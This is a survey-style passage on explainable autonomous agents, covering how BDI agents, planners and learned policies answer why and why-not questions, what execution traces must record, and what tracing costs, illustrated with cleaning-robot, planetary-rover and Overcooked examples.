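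Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each explanation refers to an earlier moment and eventually there are no earlier moments left to discuss. They also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some moment, some dialogue reaches the source of the difference. To find that source, the participants should never accept a statement they disagree with and should always ask why the other believes it.

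These proofs assume that both sides apply the rules of the agent language correctly. Dennis and Oren admit that real people may forget a belief or fail to apply a rule. In the examples, a second piece of software took the person's role. A programmer could probably take that role, but the owner of a cleaning robot might not know which plan they had expected it to use. A dialogue may also reveal only one disagreement, and the participants then have to update their traces and start again to find the next.

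### Cut-offs and dictionaries

A simpler approach is to stop early and let the user ask for more, as Koeman and colleagues do with their default cut-offs. Parts of their explanations are links. A user who asks why a robot lifted some rubble can click on its belief that it was at a certain location to see where that belief came from.

The system doesn't need to guess a foil, but it cuts every answer off at the same kind of place, whatever the user wanted to know. If the useful fact lies three steps back, the user has to click in the right direction three times. Koeman and colleagues would like to let users choose how much detail they see, much as programmers can choose how much a program writes to its log.

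Their dictionaries change only the wording. For the oil-rig drone, the developers' dictionary turns "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2", which is easier to read but still requires the user to know what route2 is. Other entries in the translated log can be even more obscure, such as an instruction to "respond to the event start which has no plan yet". This describes how the program works internally, which an end user has no reason to know. Such an entry should be left out or rewritten from the user's point of view, as in Yan and colleagues' account for end users.

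### When the system guesses the wrong foil

The shorter an answer is, the more it matters that the system has the right foil. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot cooking a pancake flips it with a spatula once the first side is done. The full answer includes the fact that the first side was ready. The contrastive answer is just "I did this because I have a spatula." Its foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which also requires the first side to be ready, so the filter removed that factor. But someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready.

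Another scenario seems to have the same problem. A drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it heads for a charging station. The contrastive answer is that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not there yet. Most people would surely want to know why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the answer leaves out the low battery. In a survey covered in a later section, people preferred the full answer in both scenarios. For the pancake case, Winikoff suggests the likely reason is that the contrastive answer used the wrong foil.

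Combining the answers for all valid foils reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a valid foil must be another action in the tree. If someone means "Why now instead of in a minute?", the foil is waiting, which the programmer may not have included as an action. The combined answer can then omit a condition that every alternative in the tree shares, such as the pancake being ready.

Winikoff recommends having the user state the foil. If the user doesn't, the system can ask. *Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021) describes a simulated robot that asks which object a person means. In one example, someone asks why the robot picked up "the yellow object" when the scene contains a yellow cylinder, a yellow block and a yellow rubber duck. The robot judges that the person probably doesn't mean the duck, asks whether they mean the cylinder or the block, and then answers the original question.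 A robot could ask about foils in a similar way.

The coffee agent could get its list of possible foils from the tree. It would not always need to ask about each one, because going to Ann's office or the shop leads to the same six factors. It could ask, "Do you mean why I didn't use a colleague's card, or why I didn't get coffee somewhere else?" It should also accept "neither", since the person may have expected it to make tea, which is not in the tree.

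## What must a trace record, and what does recording cost?

Even if the robot has identified the foil its owner has in mind, it can answer only if it stored the information it needs during the run. A designer can work out what to store from the questions people are likely to ask, as the table shows for the cleaning robot.

| Question | What the trace must store | An answer lost without it |
|---|---|---|
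| What did you do, and when? | Each action and its time | "I mopped the bathroom at 9:20 and again at 10:00." |
| Why did you do that? | The goal posted, the plan chosen and the context condition that held | "I had to clean a room, and the bathroom was empty." |
| Which task was that for? | An identifier for the intention behind each step | "I was driving to the bathroom, not to my charger." |
| Why did you believe that? | Each new belief, with its time and source | "My camera detected someone in the kitchen at 8:58." |
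| Why didn't you believe that? | Each removed belief, with its time and source | "I saw a muddy footprint at 10:15, so I stopped believing the floor was clean." |
| Why didn't you do that? (the plan was ruled out) | The context conditions that failed | "I believed someone was in the kitchen." |
| Why didn't you do that? (the plan was tried) | Each failure, with the step and the unmet condition | "I tried the kitchen first, but the door was shut." |
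| Why did you do this instead of that? | The set of applicable plans, and the preference or order applied | "The hall was empty too, but I prefer to clean the bathroom." |

The robot doesn't have to store every item, because an explainer can work some of them out afterwards. Given the robot's beliefs at nine o'clock and a copy of its program, the explainer can test the kitchen plan's context condition again and find that it was false. It can't recover random choices this way, preferences that have since changed, or the results of tests that depended on something outside the robot's beliefs, such as a clock, so the robot has to record these at the time.

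### Plans the agent didn't use

Why-not-questions require the most detailed record. If the owner asked why the robot didn't clean the hall, the explainer couldn't tell whether cleaning it had been an option from a trace that contained only the robot's beliefs, the plans it chose and the actions it took. A list of the plans that were applicable at nine o'clock would show this.

That list still omits the kitchen, because someone was in it. The explainer has to look up the kitchen plan in the plan library and test the plan's condition against the recorded beliefs. It needs the library as it was that day. If the manufacturer updated the robot overnight, an explainer using the new library might cite a condition that the robot never checked.

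Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces* (2026), also treat both the trace and the plan library as inputs to an explanation. They compare explanation with runtime verification, in which a monitor checks whether a system's behaviour obeys a specification. The monitor needs only the sequence of events, but explaining why someone went to a restaurant also requires knowing their state, such as hunger, or their surroundings, such as an empty fridge. For an agent that learns which actions to take, Ancona and colleagues propose recording the estimated values of both the action it took and each action it passed over.

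### Three ways to organise a trace

Three systems for BDI agents organise these records differently.

| | Winikoff's 2017 trace | Koeman and colleagues' event list | AgentSpeaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The entry for a goal contains the steps taken for it | One list of events in order | A series of states and steps, each with a time, plus a record of each use of a plan |
| Beliefs | The full set before and after each action | Changes only | The full set at each time |
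| Plans not used | The other applicable plans | The other applicable plans | The available plans, with their order or a preference |
| Failures | Failed actions and tests | No event for them | No published rule that uses them |
| Several tasks at once | Not supported | Intention numbers | Steps need different names in different plans |

In Winikoff's trace, the entry for the goal of cleaning a room lists the applicable plans and contains a smaller trace of the driving and mopping that followed. The explainer can find out which goal the mopping served just by looking at the entry that encloses it. This nesting relies on the agent finishing one plan before it starts another. If the robot broke off cleaning to recharge, the trip to the charger would not belong in the entry for cleaning.

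Winikoff's formal rules also produce the entry for a goal only once the goal has succeeded or failed. A system that followed them literally might never write the entry an accident investigator would need most, the one for the task the robot was doing when it broke down.

With a flat list, the agent can add each event as it happens. The events Koeman and colleagues list for Gwendolen include the creation and selection of intentions, the applicable plans, the plan selected, actions, and changes to goals and beliefs. The log gets long quickly. In their sample, seven consecutive entries deal with adopting a single goal, that the robot is holding some rubble, so the program may have to search many entries to explain an action.

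The list includes context conditions that held but not those that failed. This is enough for the system, which answers only why-questions. To answer a why-not-question, an explainer would have to reconstruct the agent's beliefs at the time and test the unlisted conditions itself.

AgentSpeaX records each use of a plan as a separate plan instance. The record includes the goal, the context condition, the time when the agent selected the plan, and the time of each step. If a robot uses the same plan to check twenty locations, the explainer can identify which use led to a particular action. The plan library can't show this, because it contains the plan only once.

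### What AgentSpeaX assumes

Winikoff and colleagues state three assumptions behind AgentSpeaX. The first is that each step appears in only one plan instance. The cleaning robot's bathroom and recharging plans both include driving, so its programmer would have to give the two driving steps different names to avoid the mix-up that intention numbers prevent in Gwendolen.

The second assumption is that the explainer may use an action's preconditions and effects only where someone has stated them. Standard programs in Jason, the version of AgentSpeak the system uses, often don't state them. Winikoff and colleagues say that the answers will then be less detailed but never unsound. Each reason given may well be correct, but the answer could still mislead. If the robot got into the bathroom only because the door was open, and nobody had listed the open door as a precondition, its answer would mention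 that the bathroom was empty but not that the door was open.

The third assumption concerns beliefs that an agent infers from other beliefs. The paper's example is a rule that a room is dirty if it contains visible debris. AgentSpeaX can handle a simple rule like this when the agent already holds all the beliefs the rule depends on. It can't trace a belief through rules that refer to themselves, depend on something being absent, or could have reached the same conclusion in several ways.

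AgentSpeaX's explanations can also include preferences, but Jason takes the first applicable plan in the program. They therefore include a preference only if the designers supply extra information about one.

AgentSpeaX can't yet explain plans triggered by a new or removed belief, because it would need to link the belief to whatever changed it. If the cleaning robot starts recharging when it comes to believe that its battery is low, AgentSpeaX couldn't explain one of the robot's most common actions. Gwendolen's event list can handle this case, because the agent creates a new intention for each change of belief and records where the change came from. AgentSpeaX also doesn't fully handle internal actions, such as sending a message, or actions with random outcomes.

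### Storing changes instead of snapshots

Both Winikoff's trace and AgentSpeaX describe the agent's complete beliefs at many points in the run. This is convenient for an explainer, but writing the complete set to disk each time would be wasteful, because few beliefs change from one step to the next.

Suppose an agent runs for 10,000 steps and has 500 beliefs, two of which change at each step. If the tracer takes a snapshot at every step, it stores 10,000 × 500 = 5 million beliefs. If it stores the 500 beliefs once and then only the changes, it stores 500 + 10,000 × 2 = 20,500 items, about 244 times fewer.

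The explainer then has to do more work. To find out what the agent believed at step 6,000, it starts from the original 500 beliefs and applies 12,000 changes. A snapshot every 1,000 steps would add 4,500 stored beliefs, but the explainer would never have to apply more than 2,000 changes.

A tracer could store even less by recording only what reaches the agent from outside, such as sensor readings and messages from other agents. A programmer would then rerun the agent with the same inputs to recover the rest. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (2017), tried this for agents written in GOAL and found it inadequate. Going back one step means restarting the agent and repeating nearly the whole run. The second run may also differ from the first, because an agent may choose at random or the computer may run several agents' steps in a different order.

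They therefore built a tracer for omniscient debugging, in which the programmer can move backwards as well as forwards through a recorded run. It stores the inputs and every change to the agent's beliefs and goals. It also stores the agent's position in the program, so that the programmer can connect a change to the code that caused it.

A tracer has to work out what really changed. If the robot adds the belief that the bathroom is clean when it already believes this, nothing changes. A tracer that recorded an addition would wrongly remove the belief when someone stepped backwards past that point. Some changes also have no matching line in the agent's program. GOAL, for example, automatically removes a goal once the agent has achieved it. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker therefore put the tracer in the interpreter, the software that runs the program, where it can detect such changes.

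### What the tracer cost

They measured how tracing affected the speed of four agents that controlled characters in the fast-moving computer game Unreal Tournament 3. For each tracing method, they ran the agents ten times, for one minute each time, and counted how many decision cycles the agents completed. The figures are averages across the four agents.

| What the tracer stored | Decision cycles per minute | Storage per minute |
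|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Inputs only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Inputs and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus places in the program | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Full snapshots | 316 | 1,560 MB |

In one minute, the agents completed about 10 percent fewer cycles with the complete tracer than with no tracing, and 90 percent fewer with full snapshots. Because the agents that took snapshots completed so few cycles, the storage figures understate how much more space snapshots need. Each cycle took up about 5 megabytes with snapshots, roughly 700 times as much as with the complete tracer.

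Earlier tools of this kind for ordinary programming languages slowed programs down by a factor of 2 to 300. They had to record low-level events such as changes to individual variables, whereas the agent tracer records only changes that matter to the agent's decisions. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because each tool was tested on different programs.

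Moving between the start and end of a one-minute run took half a second using the recorded changes and 2.5 seconds by rerunning the agent. The trace grew steadily, reaching about 50 megabytes per agent after ten minutes, a rate of about 7 gigabytes a day. That is manageable for a debugging session but could be a burden for a manufacturer that must keep months of records for possible investigations.

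By contrast, the logger that Ancona and colleagues built for Jason records far more than the changes. Their sample log from a simplified cleaning robot covers a single reasoning cycle and starts with the robot's beliefs and plans. This robot has only a few of each, so recording them adds little overhead. For a larger agent, repeating them in every cycle would cause the same problem as snapshots.

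### Does tracing change what the agent does?

A tracer that slows the agent down could make some bugs disappear, as could the Whyline's recording. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker tested for this with 84 programs for a single agent and 42 for teams of three, which first-year computer science students had written to deliver coloured blocks.

They first ran each program 100 times without tracing to find its failures. Then they counted how many more runs it took to reproduce all these failures, with and without the tracer. The experiment took almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours of computing time. Every failure also occurred with the tracer on, and no new ones appeared.

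One run was enough to reproduce all the single-agent failures. Team failures took 11 runs on average and as many as 300 in a few cases, with no statistically significant difference between tracing and no tracing (p = 0.43). Because reproducing a team failure can take so many runs, programmers have a strong reason to record it the first time it happens.

This is good evidence that the tracer doesn't hide bugs in programs like these, but the test could have been harder. It excluded runs that failed by exceeding their time limit, probably the kind of failure a slower agent is most likely to cause. It also excluded a few extreme cases that needed more than 500 runs. The test used a blocks world that Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker call rather static, not the fast game where they had measured the slowdown. A 10 percent delay could matter more for a robot that has to avoid people.

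The 10 percent figure also excludes some of the data needed to answer why-questions, because the GOAL tracer did not store sets of applicable plans or intention identifiers. Koeman and colleagues added these for Gwendolen, reusing much of the earlier method for storing traces, but published no measurement of the extra overhead. It is likely to be modest for an agent with a few plans per goal and larger for one that chooses among hundreds.

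### Reasons that were never in the program

Decades earlier, researchers found a more basic problem while working on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. One such system, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections, and its explanations developed from a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a book about the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the LISP code of the rule MYCIN was working on. The team realised that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor.

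MYCIN eventually let a doctor type WHY to learn why it was asking a question, or HOW to learn how it had reached a conclusion. It answered both by citing its rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions.

But a correct rule can still be puzzling. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay about why a simple rule on the antibiotic tetracycline and patients under seven was so hard to understand. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently discolour their growing teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but not this reason, because the rule mentioned only the patient's age and the drug.

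The gap became obvious when Clancey used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. In Clancey, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he reports his complete surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. He identified three kinds of knowledge that the rules relied on but did not state:

- **Structure:** how the ideas in the rules fit together.
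- **Strategy:** how to approach a diagnosis, such as what to consider first.
- **Support:** the facts about disease that justify a rule.

The strategy was partly hidden in the order of the conditions within each rule. The order of an agent's plans can also hide a strategy. The trace may show that the cleaning robot tries the kitchen before the bathroom, but not whether its programmer put the kitchen first for hygiene or just happened to write that plan first.

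Clancey also pointed out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because they know what the rule is for. The cleaning robot cleans only empty rooms. If the owner knows that this rule is meant to stop people tripping over the robot, they can reasonably tell it to clean around someone asleep on the sofa. They should not do so if the rule is meant to protect people from harmful fumes from the cleaning fluid.

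### Keeping a record of how the program was written

Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, made the same complaint about explanation systems in general. These systems translated a program's code, or a trace of its run, into English, which could show what the program did but not why that was reasonable. Programmers rely on those reasons when they write the program but leave them out of the code. They could attach a prepared explanation to each rule, but someone would have to update it whenever the rule changed.

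Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, proposed having a program write the expert system and keep a record of how it did so. The automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal and breaks it into more specific ones until it reaches working code. It draws on a domain model, which contains facts about the subject, and on domain principles, which describe how to act on those facts. To justify a piece of code, XPLAIN looks up the goals, facts and principles that led to it. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and reported that its explanations were better than the original program's.

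For the cleaning robot, the method might start with the goal of cleaning a room safely. The domain model would include that people can trip over a moving robot. A domain principle might be that the robot should not start a task where its movements could injure someone. The automatic programmer would use these to derive the condition that the kitchen must be empty, and would record where the condition came from. If the owner then asked why the robot cleans only empty rooms, the robot could answer that it is trying not to trip anyone.

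Even a very detailed trace of the robot's morning couldn't supply this answer, because the designers set the empty-room requirement before the robot was first switched on. They need a second record that links each plan, context condition and ordering to the reason for it. The trace then only has to identify which version of which plan the robot used. This adds almost no overhead to tracing, since the second record changes only when the program does. Ancona and colleagues mention recent research that extends agents' explanations back to their designers' original requirements.

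Most of the effort is human work. For XPLAIN, someone has to write the facts and principles in a form the automatic programmer can use, and give reasons for those principles too. Most programmers would find it easier to write a short note beside each plan, but the note might offer a tidy justification that had little to do with why they wrote the plan. XPLAIN's record comes from the process that produced the code.

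Neither kind of record proves that a rule is right. In 1993, Clancey wrote that the team had once thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He had come to see it as a rationale, often written afterwards, that helps people interpret and improve the rule. An engineer who reads that the cleaning robot needs an empty room so that nobody trips would know what to protect when changing that condition, but would need data from real homes to find out whether it prevents falls.

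## How are the questions answered for planners and learned policies?

If someone asks why a BDI agent skipped the kitchen, an explainer can look up the kitchen plan in the plan library and find the condition that failed. Many agents have no such library. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A learned policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. An agent acquires it by training, usually by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results.

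Suppose a cleaning robot controlled by a planner or a learned policy goes to the bathroom instead of the kitchen. Its trace may contain only what it observed and did at each step. That is enough to answer "What did you do?", but not "Why didn't you go to the kitchen?" Nobody wrote a kitchen plan in advance, so an explainer can't point to a test that the plan failed. The planner may have compared thousands of partial plans using a rough estimate of how far each was from the goal. The learned policy may be a neural network that turned a camera image into an action through millions of multiplications. The explainer therefore needs something besides the trace, such as the planner's description of the task or a large sample of the policy's behaviour.

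### Six questions for a planner

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer.

| Question | What a useful answer would show |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Which later action it made possible, or why it was better than what the asker would have done |
| Why didn't you do something else (that I would have done)? | A flaw in a plan that includes the asker's action, or that such a plan is no better |
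| Why is your proposal more efficient, safe or cheap than something else? | How the two plans compare on the measure the asker cares about |
| Why can't you do that? | Which requirement is unmet, or why the goal would become unreachable |
| Why do I need to replan at this point? | Which condition the rest of the plan depended on and no longer holds |
| Why do I not need to replan at this point? | Why a surprising observation doesn't affect the rest of the plan |

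Fox and colleagues reject "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to the first question, since they consider it obvious, though it is usually true. They also reject answers that give the planner's internal distance estimates, which mean nothing to most people.

One advantage of planners is that an explainer can read the same model the planner uses, because designers usually keep this model of what each action requires and changes separate from the search. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that arranges objects on a table. When asked why it picked up the blue block, the robot replies that it had to pick up the orange block, which was underneath. When asked why it didn't put a block on the tennis ball, it finds the rule against placing things on irregular surfaces and cites the ball's shape.

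Answering questions about replanning requires a list of the facts on which the rest of the plan depends. In an example from Fox and colleagues, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a structure at time 215 when it detects that two points on its route are not connected. The software checks this against its list and reports that a move planned for time 401 has become impossible. Without the list, the vehicle might not have detected the problem until it got there.

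### Answering "why not?" by planning again

These answers work when the foil was impossible. More often it was possible but worse, and the model alone doesn't show how much worse. Fox and colleagues proposed following the original plan up to the disputed point, inserting the asker's action, and having the planner work out the rest. The planner might simply undo the action and return to its original plan, so they suggested forbidding it to revisit the earlier state. Even then, it may rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

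Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers. Someone asks why Rover1 didn't take a rock sample that the plan assigned to Rover0. Without that action among Rover0's options, the planner finds a plan that takes 63 time units instead of 53. Rover1 does everything in the new plan, so the person may then ask why Rover0 does nothing. When Fox and colleagues required Rover0 to do something, the planner added a pointless drive. When they required Rover0 to achieve a goal, the planner found no plan.

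The plan had Rover0 collect the rock sample because that was the only useful job it could do. The problem description showed that Rover0 couldn't reach the soil site and that only Rover1 carried the right camera for the picture. Replanning showed how much worse the alternative was, but not this reason.

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) took up the idea of letting users try alternative actions and compare the resulting plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned it into a general method:

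1. The user chooses a form of question, such as "Why is action A not used, rather than being used?", and fills in the action.
2. The software turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the planning model.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The software checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
5. The user sees both plans and their costs, with the differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either.

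In their notation, Π is the original model, φ is the constraint, and Π × φ is the restricted model. Any plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ, so the comparison never relies on an action the original model forbids.

The main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets. In the original plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. The user asks why Tom didn't load the second pallet at shelf 6, since he was there early on. To enforce this foil, the software creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", makes the loading action produce it, and adds it to the goal. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes.

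The user can find the reason by comparing the plans. Tom has to leave shelf 6 to prepare the pallet's destination and then come back for the pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf, so Jerry waits nearby with the first pallet for about 11 minutes. The software highlights the changed actions and the cost, but the user has to work out that the robots got in each other's way.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint by including the suggested action without making any real use of it. When a user asks why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has him prepare it and then never use it. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, under which the action must contribute to a goal. In the resulting 29.0-minute plan, Tom sets a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. This meets the formal requirement, but the user learns little about whether preparing the shelf could ever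 be useful.

### What replanning can and cannot answer

Krarup and colleagues based their question forms on a study in which 15 people asked 168 questions about plans in three videos. Of these, 157 were why-questions, a far higher share than the one in ten that Wachowiak and colleagues found for household robots. Krarup's participants already knew the task and could see the plan, so they had less need to ask what happened. In the most common form, with 75 questions, they asked why an action was in the plan at all.

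To test the method's speed, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about problems from planning competitions. The planner usually had three minutes to answer each one, and it failed on 86. For the rest, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. The exact timings are out of date because they come from an ordinary computer and a planner published in 2010.

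The planner found no answer to 30 of the 120 questions about why an action was in the plan, the type people had asked most often. To answer such a question, it must find a plan without the action, and there may not be one. If there isn't, saying so would be an excellent explanation, but planners are generally poor at proving that no plan exists, so the user may see only that the planner ran out of time.

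Sometimes the new plan was better than the original. One randomly generated question led to a plan about 85 time units shorter than the original, which took 256. In such cases the agent had no good reason for rejecting the foil, because its search had missed a better plan. An explainer that always justified the original plan would hide the search's failure.

This method requires the agent's owner to keep the model, the goal, the cost measure and the planner as they were when the agent made the plan. The agent's own planner and model then produce the new plan, but this is a new computation, not a record of the original one. The planner may never have considered sending Tom for the pallet. "That would have taken 3.5 minutes longer" would be accurate, but "I rejected it because it was slower" might describe a comparison that never took place.

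Alternatives can be compared by the rules they break as well as by cost. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopping robot with two rules. It must leave the store with everything its user wants, but the more important rule is that it must not take anything it hasn't paid for. The user wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them and buys the glasses. Asked why it didn't leave with both, it constructs the alternative run and replies that this would have broken a more important rule. Asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, by buying the watch.

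Producing these answers requires the robot's rules, their priorities and a model of the store. Kasenberg and colleagues also assume that the robot found the best possible run under its rules and that each action has a predictable effect. If the robot's search missed a better option, the explanation could present that oversight as a principled decision.

### Correcting the asker's picture of the task

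Krarup and colleagues point out that people question plans for two reasons. They may not have worked through the consequences of the alternative they suggest, and replanning with that alternative does this for them. They may also understand the task differently, and then a second plan may look as strange to them as the first.

Suppose a cleaning robot takes five minutes to reach the kitchen through the hall, and its owner asks why it didn't take the three-minute route across the patio. The owner doesn't know that the patio door is locked, that someone has moved the charger, or that the robot's battery is wearing out. Only the locked door explains the robot's choice of route, so the robot should mention only that.

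Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and co-authors proposed in 2017, finds such corrections automatically. It lists the differences between the agent's model and the asker's, then looks for a small set of corrections that would make the agent's plan the best one in the asker's model too. Three differences give only eight possible sets to check, but 20 give more than a million, so a program can't simply try them all.

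*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) gives a general test for a successful explanation. The asker should be able to work out that the task leads to the agent's plan, and that the foil either doesn't follow or is no better. This test is demanding. The locked-door explanation passes easily, but an owner who learned ten new facts about a delivery schedule might still be unable to work out the best plan.

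The main difficulty is that the agent must already have the asker's model or learn it, perhaps from earlier questions. If the robot wrongly assumes that its owner knows about the locked door, it may mention the battery instead. Krarup and colleagues avoid this requirement by having the asker supply constraints, and Dennis and Oren avoid it with a dialogue in which each side reveals its beliefs a few at a time.

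The asker may also be right. If the owner unlocked the patio door that morning, the robot should correct its own model rather than the asker's. Reconciliation accurately reports the model the agent used, but can't show whether that model matches the house.

### Summarising a learned policy in named conditions

A learned policy often has no model of the task that an explainer could read or change. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) instead summarises what the agent does. A person supplies named conditions, such as "the kitchen is empty", and a test for each. The software then counts how often the agent takes each action under each combination of conditions.

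Here are some invented observations of a robot with a learned policy:

| Kitchen empty | Floor dirty | Battery above 30% | Times observed | Times it mopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 200 | 194 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 150 | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 90 | 0 |

To answer "When do you mop?", the software looks for a short description that covers the situations where the robot usually mops and excludes the others. The answer is "When the kitchen is empty, the floor is dirty and my battery is above 30%." To answer "What do you do when your battery is low?", it selects the situations where the battery is low and reports what the robot usually does in them, such as driving to the charger.

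To answer "Why didn't you mop?", the method compares the current situation with the most similar ones in which the robot does mop. If the kitchen was empty and dirty but the battery was at 20 percent, only one condition differs, so the robot gives its battery level as the reason. This contrastive answer compares two situations rather than two actions in the same situation.

Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written controllers and to two kinds of learned policy, including one that used a deep neural network. It can cover such different programs because it describes their behaviour without examining their internal workings. Its answers therefore come from a model fitted to that behaviour.

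Such a model can get the reason wrong even when it predicts well. Suppose people always turn off the kitchen light when they leave, and the robot has learned to mop when the light is off. If the named conditions don't include the light, the explanation will be that the robot mops when the kitchen is empty. But if the owner goes out and leaves the light on, the robot won't mop.

Besides the trace of the run in question, the method needs the condition tests and records of many other runs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise storing the original observations as well as the summary, because someone may later want different conditions. An engineer who has the camera images could add "the light is off" and recount, but one who has only the table above would have to observe the robot again.

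### Adding purposes to the summary

"I mop when the floor is dirty" still leaves out what the robot is trying to achieve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues try to add this goal with intention-aware policy graphs. In a policy graph, each point is a combination of conditions, and the links between points are the agent's actions. Each link has a probability, estimated from how often the agent took that action and ended up in that next situation.

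A person then proposes desires that the agent might have. Each desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire there, such as mopping when the robot is in a dirty kitchen. The strength of the agent's intention to fulfil desire d from situation s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) × P(a_d | end of p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire. P(p) is the probability of the path, and the last term is the probability that the agent then takes the action a_d, which fulfils the desire.

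Suppose the robot goes from the hall to the dirty kitchen 80 percent of the time, and mops on 90 percent of those visits. If it can't end up mopping any other way, its intention to mop is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the hall. The explainer reports an intention only if it is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. If asked what the robot intends to do, the explainer would answer that it intends to mop the kitchen. If asked why the robot drove there, it would answer that the drive raised the chance of mopping from 0.72 to 0.9. To answer "How will you do it?", the explainer follows the links to a likely route.

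A high threshold makes the reported intentions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. In 2024, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents that cook onion soup in the video game Overcooked. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to an agent 77 percent of the time, and the agent fulfilled it in 91 percent of cases. In another kitchen, they could explain soup-delivery specialists only about 15 percent of the time, because these agents seemed to spend most of the game idle.

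The gaps can be informative. One agent's behavior was inexplicable for about 80 steps, and a closer look showed that its partner had not passed it a plate. Later the same agent reached a situation that wasn't in the graph, even though the graph was based on 1,500 games.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also used the graph to play the game, with each action chosen as often as the agent had chosen it. In one kitchen, graphs that left out the partner's position apparently scored no points, while the original agent and its partner averaged 108. Adding the position brought the score back to about the original level but hardly changed the measures of how reliable and complete the explanations were. A graph can therefore do well on those measures while leaving out information the agent needs to do its job.

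The method can't properly answer why-not-questions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that answering them would require a causal model of the agent's surroundings, because a graph contains only statistics about what the agent did. The nearest substitute is to ask why the agent would take the other action and compare the answer with the one for the action it took. This fails if the agent never took the other action in that situation, which is likely when a person is surprised that it didn't.

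*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars. In one scene, a car is moving fast with something ahead of it, and the graph gives a probability of 0.993 that the car intends to keep to its lane. The answer to how it would do so lists braking, accelerating and going straight. Since all three serve that intention, the intention can't explain why the car would brake instead of accelerating, so Winikoff's filter would drop it from a contrastive answer.

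In a second scene, the car is moving slowly across a lane divider. The best action for changing to the right-hand lane is to accelerate and turn right, but the car brakes. The paper's questions are why it braked and, as a substitute for a why-not-question, why it would have turned. Adding further desires is left to future work. The graph can't show avoiding a collision as the car's purpose unless someone has proposed it as a desire, even though it may be obvious to a passenger.

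### Keeping the parts of a reward separate

Many learning agents choose actions by estimating the total future reward each would bring. Suppose a robot can go around a sleeping dog or squeeze past it. It estimates the values at 5 and 3, so it goes around. The robot could explain from these numbers only that going around was worth 2 more.

In reward decomposition, the designers divide the reward into meaningful components before training. Here the components are cleaning progress and safety. The agent learns a separate estimate of the expected future reward for each component and picks the action with the highest sum. The sum is Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a), where Q_c(s, a) is the expected future reward of type c from taking action a in situation s.

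| Action | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go around the dog | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B: squeeze past the dog | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| A minus B | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The robot can now answer "Why did you go around instead of squeezing past?" by saying that it expected going around to lose 2 points of progress but gain 4 of safety. If there were more components, it could shorten the answer by naming only enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. For example, if going around also saved a little battery power, the robot could leave that out, because the gain in safety alone outweighed the lost progress.

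This answer describes the agent's own computation if the agent chooses by the sum. Several of the Overcooked agents don't, because they were trained with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Estimating reward components for such an agent afterwards would again mean fitting a model to its behaviour. Agents also sometimes act at random while learning, and the trace should mark those actions, since no difference in value explains them.

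Ancona and colleagues propose recording the values of the actions not taken. Here, each component's values would be recorded separately, so six actions and two components need 12 numbers per step. Alternatively, the owner can keep a copy of the trained agent as it was that day, with the exact input it received, and recompute the numbers later.

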